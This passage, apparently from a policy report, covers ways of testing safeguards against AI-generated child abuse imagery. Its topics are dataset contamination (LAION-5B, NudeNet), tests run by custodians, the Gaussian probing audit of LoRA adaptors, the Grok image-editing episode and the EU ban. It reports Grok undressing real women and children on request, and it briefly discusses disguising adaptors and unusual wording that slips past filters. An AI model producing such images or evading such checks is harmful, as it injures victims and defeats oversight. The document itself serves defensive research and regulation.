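The result of a hash check depends heavily on which hash list is used. The IWF's hashes found less than 1% of the 2,236 links, so a researcher who had screened the dataset with that list alone would have missed almost all of them. C3P's hashes found about half.

LAION calls 2,236 an upper bound and says that many of the links were probably dead by then, but it is an upper bound only for pictures that the three sources already knew about and whose files had not changed. Exact fingerprints stop matching if someone resizes or recompresses a picture. PhotoDNA can match a slightly altered picture, but only if it is still online, and about 30% of the links Thiel checked were dead. Each method therefore misses pictures that the other can find. Thiel guessed that the true number was two to five times what his team had found.

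If LAION had removed only those 2,236 links, anyone could have compared the new version with the old one to get a list of links to suspected CSAM. LAION therefore removed about 65 million entries from one version and 176 million from another, which hid the suspected links among harmless ones. It released both in August 2024 as Re-LAION-5B. People with an old copy can delete everything that is missing from the new one without learning which links were suspected.

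This doesn't fix models already trained on the old dataset. Thiel told Hendrix that most of the harm came from those models and that he knew of no platform that had removed them.

### The NudeNet findings

NudeNet is a dataset of more than 700,000 images for training software to detect nudity. This makes it an obvious source of images for testing the part of a safeguard that detects sexual content. Its images came from social media, image-hosting services and adult pornography websites. Academic Torrents, a file-sharing site for researchers, had offered it since June 2019.

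In October 2025 the Canadian Centre for Child Protection (C3P) announced that it had checked the dataset with image-matching technology and manual review. It found nearly 680 images that it knew or suspected to be sexual abuse or exploitation material, or other harmful material, involving minors (*Child sexual abuse and exploitation images identified in dataset*). More than 120 of them showed identified or known victims. Unpublished's *Dataset used to train AI models contains child sex abuse images* (2025) gives this figure as 120 victims, but C3P counted images, and one victim may appear in several.

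The total of 680 includes suspected and otherwise harmful images, so it is not a count of confirmed CSAM. It could also be too low, since C3P did not search for abuse images it didn't already know about.

C3P found more than 250 academic works that had cited the dataset, used it, or used a classifier trained on it. It reviewed 50 of them and found that 13 had used the dataset and 29 had used the classifier. C3P does not describe the 50 as a random sample in its release, so these numbers can't be scaled up to the full set.

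About one NudeNet image in 1,000 was on C3P's list, compared with about one LAION-5B link in 2.6 million in LAION's recount. The two checks used different methods and criteria, but that alone is unlikely to explain such a large difference. A dataset that consists largely of nude pictures from the web, collected without proof of age, is much more likely to include minors than a general one.

Downloading even a small part of NudeNet would have been risky. A random sample of 1,000 images would have had a 62% chance of containing at least one flagged image, and a sample of 10,000 would have contained about ten. If those ten were illegal, an American researcher who deleted them immediately would still not have qualified for the federal defence, which covers at most two images.

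US law criminalizes only "knowing" possession, so a researcher who downloaded NudeNet in 2020 without suspecting that it contained illegal images could argue that the law did not apply. That argument is weaker for someone who has read C3P's findings and still keeps a copy. But researchers who delete the dataset can no longer rerun their original experiments, so the 13 studies that used it have become harder to check.

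An innocent user can also be harmed without being prosecuted. 404 Media's *A Developer Accidentally Found CSAM in AI Data* reports that Google suspended the accounts of Mark Russo, an app developer, after he uploaded the dataset to his Google Drive without knowing it contained CSAM. His report to a child-safety organisation eventually led to the dataset's removal, but he was locked out of his accounts for months.

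The contamination would barely have affected most published results. If 0.1% of the images in a test set are illegal, they can change an accuracy score by at most 0.1 percentage points. Researchers were therefore unlikely to notice the problem from their results.

Researchers who used only the trained classifier did not need the images, but they would have struggled to find out which images it had been trained on. *Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age of AI* (2026) explains that to test whether a model was trained on a particular picture, testers must know which picture to look for.

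C3P recommends that people who distribute or use datasets take steps to keep CSAM out, if necessary with help from an organisation that can verify images. It also wants university ethics boards to ask where training data came from, and distributors to give users a way to report illegal content. The history of LAION-5B supports the recommendation on reporting. A user flagged a suspicious entry in August 2022, and one of the dataset's engineers did not reply until March 2023, according to 404 Media.

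Hash screening removes only known illegal images, so a careful tester also needs evidence that the people in sexual pictures are adults. Kathryn Seigfried-Spellar, a forensic researcher at Purdue University who may lawfully work with CSAM, told 404 Media that she does not collect pictures from adult forums because she can't verify the age of the people who post them. A small set of pictures from adults with documented ages and consent would be a safer proxy than a large one from the web.

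### Sending the classifier to the images

A developer can avoid these risks by sending the classifier to a custodian, an organisation that may lawfully hold CSAM, such as a police laboratory, hotline or national centre. The custodian installs the classifier on a computer cut off from the internet and runs it on images that its analysts have already labelled. It then compares the classifier's outputs with the labels and sends the developer only the totals. NIST tests age estimators in much the same way, but with lawful photographs.

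Custodians hold the images on different legal grounds. The IWF, which could be an authorised tester under the UK's new defence, works under an agreement with the Crown Prosecution Service. Seigfried-Spellar and a colleague at Purdue have law-enforcement status and work in a secure police facility, according to 404 Media. In Brazil, *Leveraging Self-Supervised Learning for Scene Classification in Child Sexual Abuse Imagery* (Valois, Macedo and colleagues, 2024) has a co-author who belongs to both a university and the Federal Police.

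This kind of test can also cover pictures that proxy methods handle badly. Tech Policy Press' *Why AI Model Cards Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety* points out that a classifier trained on confirmed CSAM can recognise abuse when the child's face is hidden or the nudity is not explicit. A combination of nudity detection and age estimation may miss both kinds of picture, and only a test on real material can show how often.

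### A test on a Polish hotline's images

*Detecting sexually explicit content* is a rare published study that tested the same classifier on illegal images and on a lawful proxy. The researchers worked with Dyżurnet, a Polish public hotline that collects reports of illegal content. They ran their models remotely on an isolated server and received aggregated results. Only the hotline's staff could see the restricted images.

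Of the 7,688 images in the test set, 4,918 were sexually explicit and 2,770 were neutral, though almost half of the neutral ones contained nudity or mild erotic content. The classifier detected only whether an image was sexually explicit, because the researchers left age estimation to a separate model.

The researchers trained versions of the classifier on different collections and tested each one on the hotline's images and on Pornography-2K, a public set of adult pornography and lawful non-pornographic pictures. If a version had been trained on hotline images, they tested it on images held back from training.

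| Training images | Accuracy on hotline images | Accuracy on Pornography-2K |
|---|---|---|
| Hotline images | 89.57% | 74.47% |
| Pornography-2K and everyday photographs only | 70.99% | 79.41% |
| All of these | 90.17% | 81.07% |

A company without access to illegal images could have built only the version in the second row. In the company's own test, that version would have been 79% accurate, but it was 71% accurate on the hotline's images. Even 71% overstates how well the classifier works, because labelling every picture explicit would have scored 64% on the same images.

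This is direct evidence of the dataset shift that proxy tests cannot measure, but it doesn't show how much of the gap comes from the presence of children. The researchers note that definitions of sexual content vary between the datasets, and that adult pornography often consists of video frames that are not explicit on their own. The mix of explicit and neutral pictures may also differ. The gap could be larger or smaller for another classifier.

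An accuracy of 90.17% does not give the miss rate either. It corresponds to about 756 errors in 7,688 images, so the classifier could have missed anywhere from none of the explicit pictures, if every error was a false alarm, to 15% of them, if every error was a miss. A custodian should therefore report misses and false alarms separately, so that a developer can use the detection rate to estimate how well the classifier would work alongside an age estimator.

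The researchers could still diagnose some errors without seeing illegal material. They ran an early version of the classifier on everyday photographs and found that it wrongly flagged people eating, close-ups of hands and scenes with a bed. Adding neutral photographs to the training data fixed those false alarms. They could not inspect the illegal images that the classifier missed, which are the errors that matter most for a safeguard.

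### Limits of custodian tests

Few organisations are allowed to hold CSAM, and they have other work to do. Dyżurnet's staff had labelled more than 19,000 images but added detailed annotations to only 7,688, because those take longer. Thorn's engineers already face delays, which would grow if every developer asked for a test of every new version.

A custodian's collection also reflects what people have reported. In Dyżurnet's set, 45% of the marked people were girls and 3% were boys, so a separate result for boys would be much less precise than one for girls.

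Custodians' labels may also be wrong. In *The challenges of identifying and classifying child sexual exploitation*, five analysts from a specialist UK police unit judged the same 100 images for whether a child was present, the child's approximate age and the image's severity under UK law. Their agreement ranged from moderate to good. If analysts disagree about whether a person is a child, some of a classifier's apparent errors may be labelling errors. A custodian can have several people label each image, but this exposes more staff to the material.

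Older holdings may be a poor test of today's generators. The Internet Watch Foundation's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* describes a sharp increase in realistic AI-generated videos in 2025. A classifier that works well on earlier photographs might miss newer material. Hash matching can't catch newly generated images either, because they are not yet on any hash list. The best available test images are probably the AI-generated ones hotlines have recently received. Most of that material comes from open-source models, though, so it may differ from what a particular company's generator would produce.

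Outsiders can't fully reproduce a custodian's test because other laboratories aren't allowed to obtain the images. A company could also have several custodians test its product and publish only the best result. Laranjeira, Macedo and colleagues (2022), in *Seeing without Looking*, argue that the images should always remain solely with law enforcement, and offer a way to give researchers information about the data without showing it to them. A custodian could publish similar information about its test set, such as the children's ages and the images' sources and dates, along with every result it returned for a company's product. If two custodians in different countries got similar results from the same classifier, outsiders would have more reason to trust those results.

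A developer who repeatedly tests a classifier and adjusts it after every score may end up fitting it to one custodian's images instead of improving it generally. *Minimizing Risk Through Minimizing Model-Data Interaction* (Coelho, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) proposes a protocol for designing classifiers with lawful substitute tasks, so that the models have as little contact as possible with real abuse images. This reduces the risk of a leak. It also suits a custodian with limited time, because the developer can do most of the work on lawful data and save the illegal images for a final check.

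Even a perfect custodian test would leave open whether a generator can make new illegal images, which most custodians may not create either.

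## Auditing a model without generating an image

An auditor can examine a model's internals for signs that it can produce CSAM, without generating an image. *Evaluation without Generation* (Suriyakumar, Sekhari and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method for this called Gaussian probing, which MIT announced in July 2026. The researchers, from MIT, Boston University and Thorn, tested it on 126 files that adapt image generators to produce CSAM, and it identified all of them.

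The method examines these adapting files, not whole generators. Offenders use them to make open-source models depict particular children. Websites such as Civitai and Hugging Face host such files for ordinary purposes, but people also upload some abusive ones. Civitai has reported that people trained hundreds of thousands of new adapting files in one month. Prompting each one and inspecting the results would be impractical even if it were legal.

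### What the auditor needs

Most of these files use a technique called low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. An image model contains millions or billions of numbers, called weights, that determine what it draws. LoRA keeps these weights fixed and trains a compact set of changes to add to them. For a layer with 1,000 × 1,000 weights, a full set of changes would take a million numbers, while a rank-4 LoRA uses two tables of 4,000 numbers each. Suriyakumar and colleagues call the resulting file an adaptor, and the original model is called the base model. Someone who trains an adaptor on watercolours can load it into the base model to get pictures in that style.

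To run the audit, a platform needs the adaptor, its base model and a classifier trained on adaptors whose purpose is already known, including some made for CSAM. It doesn't need the training pictures, a prompt or any sample output. A body that may lawfully hold the CSAM adaptors could train the classifier and give platforms only the finished version, which contains no pictures or adaptors.

### From random noise to a verdict

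The models in the study are diffusion models. They start with random noise and remove it in steps until they have a compressed version of a picture, which a separate decoder turns into visible pixels. Gaussian probing records what happens during the steps and leaves out the decoder:

1. The auditor adds the adaptor's changes to the base model.
2. The auditor feeds in random noise, drawn from a normal (Gaussian) distribution, without a prompt. Every adaptor gets the same noise, so that differences in the results come from the adaptors.
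3. While the model removes the noise over 30 steps, software records the activations, which are the numbers passing through selected internal layers.
4. The software averages the activations over all the steps and noise samples.
5. A classifier compares the averages with those of known adaptors and labels the new one as ordinary, adult sexual content or CSAM.

In its simplest form, the average is

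Φ(Δ) = (1 / *mT*) Σⱼ Σₜ *H*ₜ(Δ, νⱼ)

Here Δ is the adaptor's set of changes, νⱼ is the *j*th noise sample, *m* is the number of noise samples and *T* is the number of steps. *H*ₜ(Δ, νⱼ) is the list of activations at step *t* when the adapted model starts from that noise. The two Σ signs add up these lists over every noise sample and step. The result, Φ(Δ), is a list of averages that serves as the adaptor's profile.

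The classifier calculates a score for each of the three labels by multiplying each average in the profile by a number it learned in training, adding up the results and adding a constant. It then converts the scores into probabilities and picks the most likely label. The researchers trained a classifier for each of several layers and combined the classifiers' predictions.

The researchers use an approximation to explain why this might work. If the adaptor's changes are small, the activations shift by roughly *J* × Δ, where *J* measures how sensitive each activation is to each weight. The profile therefore mostly reflects changes that affect how the model draws. More noise samples make the averages more precise. But the classifier can succeed only if adaptors made for different content have different profiles, which the researchers had to establish by experiment.

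In an invented example of the arithmetic, a platform wants to know whether someone trained an adaptor on watercolours. Its software records two activations over two steps for each of two noise samples.

| Noise sample | Step | First activation | Second activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 2 | 1.0 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Average | | 0.8 | 0.2 |

Suppose the classifier has learned from known adaptors to calculate 5 × the first average − 5 × the second − 1. The score is 2, and the standard conversion for two labels, 1 / (1 + *e*⁻ˢ) for a score *s*, turns that into an 88% probability that the adaptor was trained on watercolours. An adaptor trained on photographs of bicycles might have averages of 0.3 and 0.4, which give a score of −1.5 and a probability of 18%. The classifier has learned only that a first average well above the second is common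 among adaptors trained on watercolours, and neither activation means "watercolour" by itself.

### Tests with lawful stand-ins

Suriyakumar and colleagues first used adult pornography as a stand-in for CSAM. They trained 1,000 adaptors on ordinary pictures and 1,000 on pornography, and evaluated the method on the base models Stable Diffusion 1.5, SDXL 1.0 and FLUX.1-dev. They chose the training settings at random so that a classifier could not separate the two groups by a difference in settings, such as longer training for pornographic adaptors.

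This stand-in again raised the problem of using images collected from the web. The researchers used Thorn's detection software to remove possible CSAM from the datasets, but acknowledged that intimate pictures of adults who had not consented might remain. They said they would delete the adult datasets and the adaptors trained on them when the paper was published. Deleting them limits further harm to the people in the pictures but makes the experiment harder to repeat.

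The researchers compared Gaussian probing with a simpler classifier that uses a compressed version of the adaptor's weights. Both were almost perfect on new adaptors trained on familiar datasets. In a harder test, the researchers left one ordinary and one pornographic dataset out of the classifiers' training, then tested the classifiers on adaptors made from those datasets. The simpler method did better on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and FLUX.1-dev, and Gaussian probing did better on SDXL.

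The researchers still prefer Gaussian probing because it seems to respond more to content. The simpler classifier could often tell which of two pornographic datasets an adaptor came from, while on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and FLUX.1-dev Gaussian probing did little better than chance. They conclude that the simpler method did better because it picked up quirks of the datasets. This explains only part of the result, because recognising familiar datasets should not help much with datasets the classifier has never seen. The adaptor's numbers may also contain useful information about content.

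The evidence from adaptors made by other people is stronger. The researchers collected 493 ordinary and 525 adult adaptors for SDXL from Civitai. They measured performance by AUROC, the chance that a classifier gives a random adult adaptor a higher score than a random ordinary one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The two methods initially scored almost the same, with 0.920 for the simpler one and 0.924 for Gaussian probing.

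But the adult adaptors tended to make larger changes to the base model, and the simpler classifier relied partly on that difference. When the researchers put the changes in the test adaptors on a common scale, the simpler classifier's AUROC fell to 0.832, while Gaussian probing's rose slightly to 0.943.

### Tests on adaptors made for CSAM

For the main test, the researchers accessed real CSAM adaptors through organisations authorised to hold them. They say they never possessed the adaptors or any CSAM themselves. They compared these adaptors with about 1,000 ordinary and adult ones from Civitai.

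| Base model | CSAM adaptors | Missed | Highest miss rate consistent with the result (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 18 | 0 | 15% |
| SDXL 1.0 | 34 | 0 | 8% |
| FLUX.1-dev | 74 | 0 | 4% |

The last column assumes that the adaptors are independent. If one person made several of them, or trained several on the same pictures, the true miss rate could be higher. The simpler method did much worse on this task, with an AUROC between 0.68 and 0.87, probably because it has to learn from many numbers per adaptor and had few CSAM adaptors as examples.

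The paper doesn't name the authorised organisations or explain how anyone verified what the adaptors were for. The researchers say they left this out to avoid helping people find the files, and offer the lawful experiments as evidence that the method works. The secrecy is justified, but it means outsiders have to take the labels on trust. The paper also doesn't report that an independent team has repeated the test.

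The classifier may also have learned where the adaptors came from. The ordinary and adult ones came from Civitai and the CSAM ones from the authorised organisations, so the groups may differ in training software, settings or their makers' habits. If the organisations ran their adaptors on different computers, small numerical differences between machines could also separate the groups. Suriyakumar and colleagues reply that these numerical differences should affect all categories alike, but that is true only if each machine processed adaptors of every kind. A better control would include ordinary and adult adaptors from the same sources as the CSAM ones, all run on the same machine.

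Zewe reports "100 percent accuracy" in the MIT News article *New method aims to keep kids safe from illegal AI-generated content*. That figure is the share of CSAM adaptors the method found, and it leaves out false alarms. The method wrongly labelled 4.2% of ordinary adaptors as CSAM on FLUX.1-dev, compared with under 1% on the other two models. This may be partly because the researchers could use only four noise samples per adaptor for FLUX.1-dev, instead of 512. Across the three models, the method also labelled about 2% to 4% of adult adaptors as CSAM. The researchers suggest that some of these may have been trained on CSAM, and say somebody should check.

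The paper makes a weaker claim than the article. It presents the results as evidence that the method can separate these groups, and does not claim "near-perfect detection in deployment settings".

False alarms would be a serious problem on a large platform. If 100 of 100,000 new adaptors were made for CSAM, and the method flagged all of them along with 2% of the rest, the platform would have 2,098 flagged files. Fewer than one in 20 of those would have been made for CSAM, and staff could not lawfully generate images to check them. They could look at each file's description and the uploader's other files, or send the most suspicious cases to an authorised body. A flag is therefore better used as a reason to hold a file for review than as proof against the uploader.

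### Capability and safeguards

Gaussian probing estimates whether someone trained a particular adaptor on CSAM. It doesn't establish whether a model can produce CSAM, because a model can gain that ability in other ways. A harmless experiment by Kale and colleagues with hair colour and eyeglasses shows how little material that may take. Their training data included only 64 pictures of people in eyeglasses, none of whom had black hair, yet the model produced someone with black hair and eyeglasses in about one attempt in ten. With 250 such pictures, it succeeded in more than a quarter of attempts.

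The numbers may not apply to a commercial generator, but a base model that can combine concepts like this has no adaptor to examine, so the published method would not flag it. Suriyakumar and colleagues accept this limit, and also exclude abilities that arise when people combine several adaptors. They argue that direct training on CSAM is still an important part of the problem, and the one most closely tied to the file a platform receives. They hope to find out whether the method can work on base models.

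Even a perfect measure of a model's capability would not show whether a safeguard works. If one website runs an adapted model behind a prompt filter and an output classifier, and another runs the same model with no checks, Gaussian probing gives the same result for both. It therefore cannot show how many forbidden requests get past the first site's safeguards, or that the second site has none.

A platform deciding whether to let people download an adaptor should measure capability, because a downloader can run the file without the platform's filters. A low capability score would reassure a regulator assessing a hosted service, but the regulator would still need the miss rate of the whole system.

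Open models are also easier to access, because an open platform already has the adaptors that users upload and anyone can download an open base model. Companies that offer a generator only through a website or an app don't usually release its weights, so an outsider would need their cooperation. In its *AI CSAM Report 2026* (2026), the IWF offers to help provide independent audits before and after a model's launch. If companies accepted, an authorised body could examine their models without the weights being published, although the method would first have to work on models without an adaptor.

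A profile depends on the internal structure of the base model, so each new base model needs a newly trained classifier. Authorised bodies would first have to find enough CSAM adaptors for that model to train it, and platforms would have no reliable test until then. The same problem would arise if people replaced LoRA with another technique.

People may also try to disguise an adaptor. Zewe reports that they would have to alter the model's inner workings carefully to avoid detection, but the only evidence for this is the rescaling test, which used adult content. The researchers acknowledge that other manipulations need study. They ask anyone who finds a weakness to report it privately and publish it only after existing users have a fix, because some organisations may already be starting to use the method with Thorn.

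### How it compares with other tests

The closest earlier method, from *What Lurks Within?* (Yuan, Ma and colleagues, 2025), also avoids generating pictures. It tests whether an adapted model has learned a particular concept by comparing how that model and its base model remove noise. On 690 models from Civitai, it was on average more than 92% accurate for concepts such as celebrities and cartoons. But according to Suriyakumar and colleagues, it requires a small set of pictures of the concept being tested, which rules it out for most people who want to test for CSAM.

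Unlike Gaussian probing, testing a disconnected prompt filter with text alone measures part of a safeguard directly and needs no access to the model's weights. The result depends on how realistic the test prompts are. Kale and colleagues warn that these prompts may not reflect what offenders write, and recommend that companies join programmes for sharing such data between platforms.

Automated red-teaming can test the whole system while reducing the number of images people have to view, but a successful attempt still creates an illegal image even if nobody looks at it.

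| Method | What it can measure | What the tester needs | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian probing | Whether someone probably trained an adaptor on CSAM | The adaptor, its base model and a trained classifier | Doesn't test any filter |
| Text-only test | The prompt filter's miss rate | Access to the filter and realistic requests | Doesn't test the model or the image checks |
| Automated red-teaming | How often the whole system fails | Access to the product and legal permission | Creates illegal images when it succeeds |

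Kale and colleagues' research agenda website lists 15 open problems, five each on building, releasing and maintaining models. One is how to minimize human exposure. Another is how to assess models automatically, and here the agenda calls for audits that produce no images. Gaussian probing partly solves this second problem. Three of the agenda's authors, all at Thorn, also worked on Gaussian probing, so the agenda's call for such audits is not independent support for the method.

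The agenda treats assessing safeguards as a separate problem. It says that existing tests mostly look at individual models, and that few studies consider how people, including offenders, use a complete service.

Kale and colleagues also carried out a simpler audit that generates nothing, in which they checked the public documentation of 14 widely used image and video generators. Five had no model or system card, and only the cards for OpenAI's Sora and Sora 2 reported an evaluation for CSAM. As they point out, a company may have safeguards it doesn't document. The check measures only disclosure, but it takes few resources, and anyone can repeat it without special access.

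### Whether an auditor may hold the model

An audit that produces no images can still create legal risk if the auditor has to possess a model made for abuse. The United Kingdom has a specific offence covering image generators made or adapted to produce CSAM. US federal law is less clear, because the main CSAM statutes concern pictures and an adaptor is a set of changes to a model's weights. But the federal definition of a visual depiction includes stored data that can be converted into an image. A prosecutor would have a stronger argument if an adaptor could reproduce a particular picture from its training data than if it had learned only general features.

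Kale and colleagues warn that seeking out models trained on CSAM "may open researchers to risk", but they don't say which law would apply. They also recommend that legislators create liability for intentionally developing or distributing models built to produce CSAM. It is therefore sensible for other researchers to use Suriyakumar and colleagues' arrangement, in which authorised organisations keep the files.

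The audit itself might also create illegal material. "We never run the model all the way to the end," Suriyakumar told Zewe. The paper describes 30 steps of noise removal without the final decoding. If those steps remove all the noise, they leave compressed data that a decoder could turn into a picture, which might be illegal if the model has a CSAM adaptor. An auditor could reduce this risk by stopping before the last steps and keeping only the averaged activations, but would need to check that the method still worked.

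Suriyakumar and colleagues also avoided adjusting the noise samples to separate the categories as well as possible, as some related methods do, though this might have made the classifier more accurate. They feared that the adjustment could produce noise that leads a model towards CSAM, and that a court might see this as intent to generate it.

A platform that screens uploads can't avoid holding the files, because users send them before anyone knows what they are. It should decide in advance who may handle a flagged adaptor, block staff from running it, and get legal advice on whether to delete it or preserve it for the police.

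## Grok's image editing in January 2026 and the European ban of December 2026

Outsiders can judge a safeguard by counting what gets past it once the product is in public use, without attacking the safeguard or inspecting the model. They had an unusually large sample in the case of Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI. On Christmas Eve 2025, Musk announced that Grok could now edit images and videos. People could ask Grok's account on X, Musk's social network, to alter someone's photograph, and it would post the result publicly.

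### Three weeks of edits

Users soon asked Grok to edit real photographs of women and children to show them in bikinis or less, and it often complied, according to CNA's *There's one easy solution to the AI porn problem*, a reprint of Pfefferkorn's January article. A few people wanted edits of themselves, but most requests were for edits of someone who had not agreed. On 7 January, the Internet Watch Foundation reported worse material: topless pictures of girls on a dark-web forum, whose users said they had made them with Grok (*Dark web users cite Grok as tool for making 'criminal imagery'*, 2026).

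On 8 January xAI began limiting some image requests to paying subscribers, which reduced the number of people who could make them but did not stop Grok from fulfilling them. Pfefferkorn contrasted this with xAI's quick intervention the previous summer, when Grok started calling itself "MechaHitler". X restricted the editing feature itself on 14 January, three weeks after the launch. The separate Grok app reportedly still undressed people in photographs after that, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*.

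By mid-January, regulators in many countries were investigating possible breaches of laws on CSAM and non-consensual sexual images, and Indonesia and Malaysia had temporarily blocked Grok. Opening an investigation does not establish that a law was broken. The counts of Grok's images came from campaigners, journalists and independent researchers.

### How outsiders counted the images

The best-known count is by the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British non-profit. Grok posted more than 4.6 million images publicly on X over 11 days, according to MLex's *X's Grok chatbot generated 3 million sexualized deepfakes in 11 days* (2026), and CCDH drew a random sample of 20,000 from them. The period began on 29 December and ended on 8 or 9 January, depending on the news report. Digital Watch's *Analysis reveals Grok generated 3 million sexualised images* explains that CCDH used automated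 tools and manual review to identify the sexualised images and confirm those in which someone appeared to be under 18.

CCDH then scaled the results up to the full 4.6 million. The table uses CCDH's figures as reported in The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. The last column adds a 95% confidence interval that accounts only for sampling error.

| | Images in the sample | Share | CCDH's estimate for all images | Range from sampling error |
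|---|---|---|---|---|
| All sexualised images | 12,995 | 65% | 3,002,712 | 2.97 to 3.03 million |
| Sexualised images that appear to show children | 101 | 0.5% | 23,338 | 19,000 to 28,000 |

The sample was large enough that sampling error has little effect on the first row. It affects the second row more, and mistakes about age could affect that row as much. If the reviewers mistook one in 1,000 of the sexualised adults for a child, that would account for 13 of the 101 images and about 3,000 of the estimated 23,338. Mistaking children for adults would make the estimate too low.

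The New York Times (2026) made its own count from 525,000 images that Grok posted between 1 and 7 January. One AI model picked out the images containing women, another judged whether they were sexual, and people checked a selection. The Decoder reports that the two analyses found at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women over nine days. Bloomberg Law's *Musk's Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026) reports a third count, by the deepfake researcher Genevieve Oh, which found about 6,700 sexually suggestive or "nudifying" images an hour over a single day.

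CCDH's total works out to about 11,400 images an hour, and the 1.8 million figure to about 8,300. The counts cover different days and use different definitions, so they need not match, but they are close enough that a single faulty classifier is unlikely to have produced the alarming numbers.

None of these figures is a count of crimes, because "sexualised" is a broader category than CSAM. A picture of a child in a bikini, for example, may fall outside the legal definition. AI Forensics (2026), a European non-profit that examined Grok's images up to 2 January, declined to give a legal assessment and acknowledged possible errors in its manual work.

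### Failures without a number of attempts

These counts show what happened with real users and the safeguards as xAI had configured them, conditions that are hard to reproduce in laboratory tests. But they don't give a miss rate, because the samples include only pictures Grok posted and leave out the requests it refused.

If each request produced one image, 23,338 results would mean that the safeguard missed 93% of 25,000 forbidden requests for sexualised images of children, but only 1.2% of two million. The same number of results could therefore come from an almost useless safeguard or from one that stopped nearly everything but faced enormous demand. Calculating the miss rate requires the number of requests, which only xAI could have supplied.

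The 0.5% in CCDH's sample is a share of all posted images, so it is not a miss rate either. It would have fallen if people had asked Grok for more pictures of cats, even with no improvement in the safeguard.

The counts also leave out anything people made privately in the Grok app. They stop before 14 January, so they can't show whether the restrictions introduced that day worked. Repeating CCDH's count a month later would have helped, though a fall could also have meant that people had lost interest.

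### The counters' own legal risk

A random sample of Grok's posts may include illegal images, and an image isn't lawful to keep just because it is public on X. At the rate CCDH found, the 525,000 images in the New York Times analysis would have included about 2,650 sexualised images of children. Many of those may have been lawful, but the American possession defence covers at most two images, and the "no real minor" defence doesn't cover an edited photograph of a recognisable child. Sending the images to another company's AI model for classification might also count as distributing them.

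A research group could reduce this risk by storing links instead of images and passing anything that seems to show a child to a hotline, as Stanford's team did when it audited LAION-5B. A sample like CCDH's would have sent the hotline only about a hundred confirmed cases, plus the false alarms. The hotline's analysts could also have said how many met the legal definition.

Such counts also depend on the company under examination letting researchers collect its posts. Marsh writes in *Sexualized images on X* that X blocked research by his organisation, AlgorithmWatch, on AI-generated sexual images.

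### Would a legal defence have prevented it?

Pfefferkorn presented the episode as a reason for Congress to pass her safe harbour. American law does deter some tests, but xAI could have found most of this failure without a safe harbour, because fewer than one in 100 of the sexualised images in CCDH's sample appeared to show a child. A tester could have uploaded photographs of consenting adult colleagues and asked for the edits that users later requested. If Grok had undressed the colleagues, xAI would have known that its editor lacked a basic safeguard. The tester could then have uploaded ordinary photographs of children and made a harmless request, such as a new background, to check whether the system recognised them as children.

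xAI could also have copied known precautions without running any tests, such as OpenAI's block on editing photographs of children or its later restriction on uploading photorealistic people. Pfefferkorn herself mentions reports that xAI allows its models to create pornography. That made its safeguard depend on judging age, which a ban on every sexual edit of a real person's photograph would mostly have avoided.

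Fear of prosecution also cannot explain why, after the launch, xAI took until 14 January to restrict the feature on X. By early January, users had already demonstrated the failure in public many thousands of times, so xAI did not need a red team to find it.

Legal protection for testing would have been more useful for finding the failures that remain after these precautions, such as a request that gets past the filters only when it is worded unusually. Fear of the law may also have kept xAI from running tests that nobody outside the company knows about. But the episode is better evidence for requiring companies to take known precautions than for protecting companies that test, and European legislators responded by imposing such a requirement.

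### The European ban

The European Union's AI Act already prohibited certain uses of AI, but the European Commission's November 2025 proposal to amend it contained nothing on sexual images. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* traces the ban to March 2026, when the Council, which represents the member states, and the European Parliament each added a version. Parliament refused to agree to the amendments without the ban, and The Next Web's *Brussels strikes deal to thin out AI Act and outlaw nudification apps* links Parliament's pressure for it to Grok. Parliament gave the amendments final approval by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to its press release *AI Act*. The regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026, and the ban applies from 2 December, according to Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026).

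The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the official wording, which adds two points to the list of prohibited practices in Article 5. Both apply to placing an AI system on the market, putting it into service or using it.

- **Point (ba)** covers systems that generate or manipulate realistic material showing an identifiable person's intimate parts, or showing that person in sexually explicit activities, without "freely-given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit consent".
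- **Point (bb)** covers systems that generate or manipulate child sexual abuse material as the EU's 2011 directive defines it, "except where a 'without right' defence applies under national law".

On their own, these points could outlaw almost any capable image generator, so a further paragraph narrows them. A provider, the company that puts the system on the market or into service, breaks the ban if making such material is the system's intended purpose. It also breaks the ban if the system's design makes the material a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" without significant technical modification, and the provider lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to prevent it reliably and to correct misuse. A deployer, an organisation or professional that uses the system, breaks the ban only if it uses the system for the purpose of making such material, not if the material results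 by accident.

The recitals, which are the explanatory notes that the European Union places before a regulation's binding articles, list measures a provider could take:

- cleaning the training data and training the model to refuse;
- filtering prompts and outputs, both through the system's design and while it runs;
- restricting use, detecting abuse and acting on reports.

Not every system needs all of these measures, but those used should be reasonable for the specific system and in line with the state of the art. They must also "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of forbidden material, even when users try foreseeable ways to get around them. If users succeed, the provider should take corrective measures that are reasonable given how it released the system, for example as open source.

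The regulation sets no maximum miss rate. With two million forbidden requests, a miss rate of 0.1% would let through 2,000 images, and a court might have to decide whether that counts as reliable prevention. The word "demonstrably" suggests that a provider will need evidence of how well its filters work, which a list of installed filters doesn't provide.

The ban would also not cover everything Grok's users made. Point (ba) covers only depictions of exposed intimate parts or sexually explicit activity, and the recitals exclude "realistic partially nude depictions where intimate parts are not revealed". A photograph Grok had edited to put a woman in a bikini would often fall outside the ban. CCDH's figure of three million images therefore cannot be used as an estimate of how many the ban would have prohibited.

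Some digital-rights campaigners disliked how legislators added the ban. *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026), by EDRi, a network of European digital-rights groups, calls it rushed and argues that the AI Act already had a proper procedure for reviewing its list of prohibitions. This complaint about process has some merit regarding testing, which the regulation leaves largely to national law.

### Whether EU law permits the test

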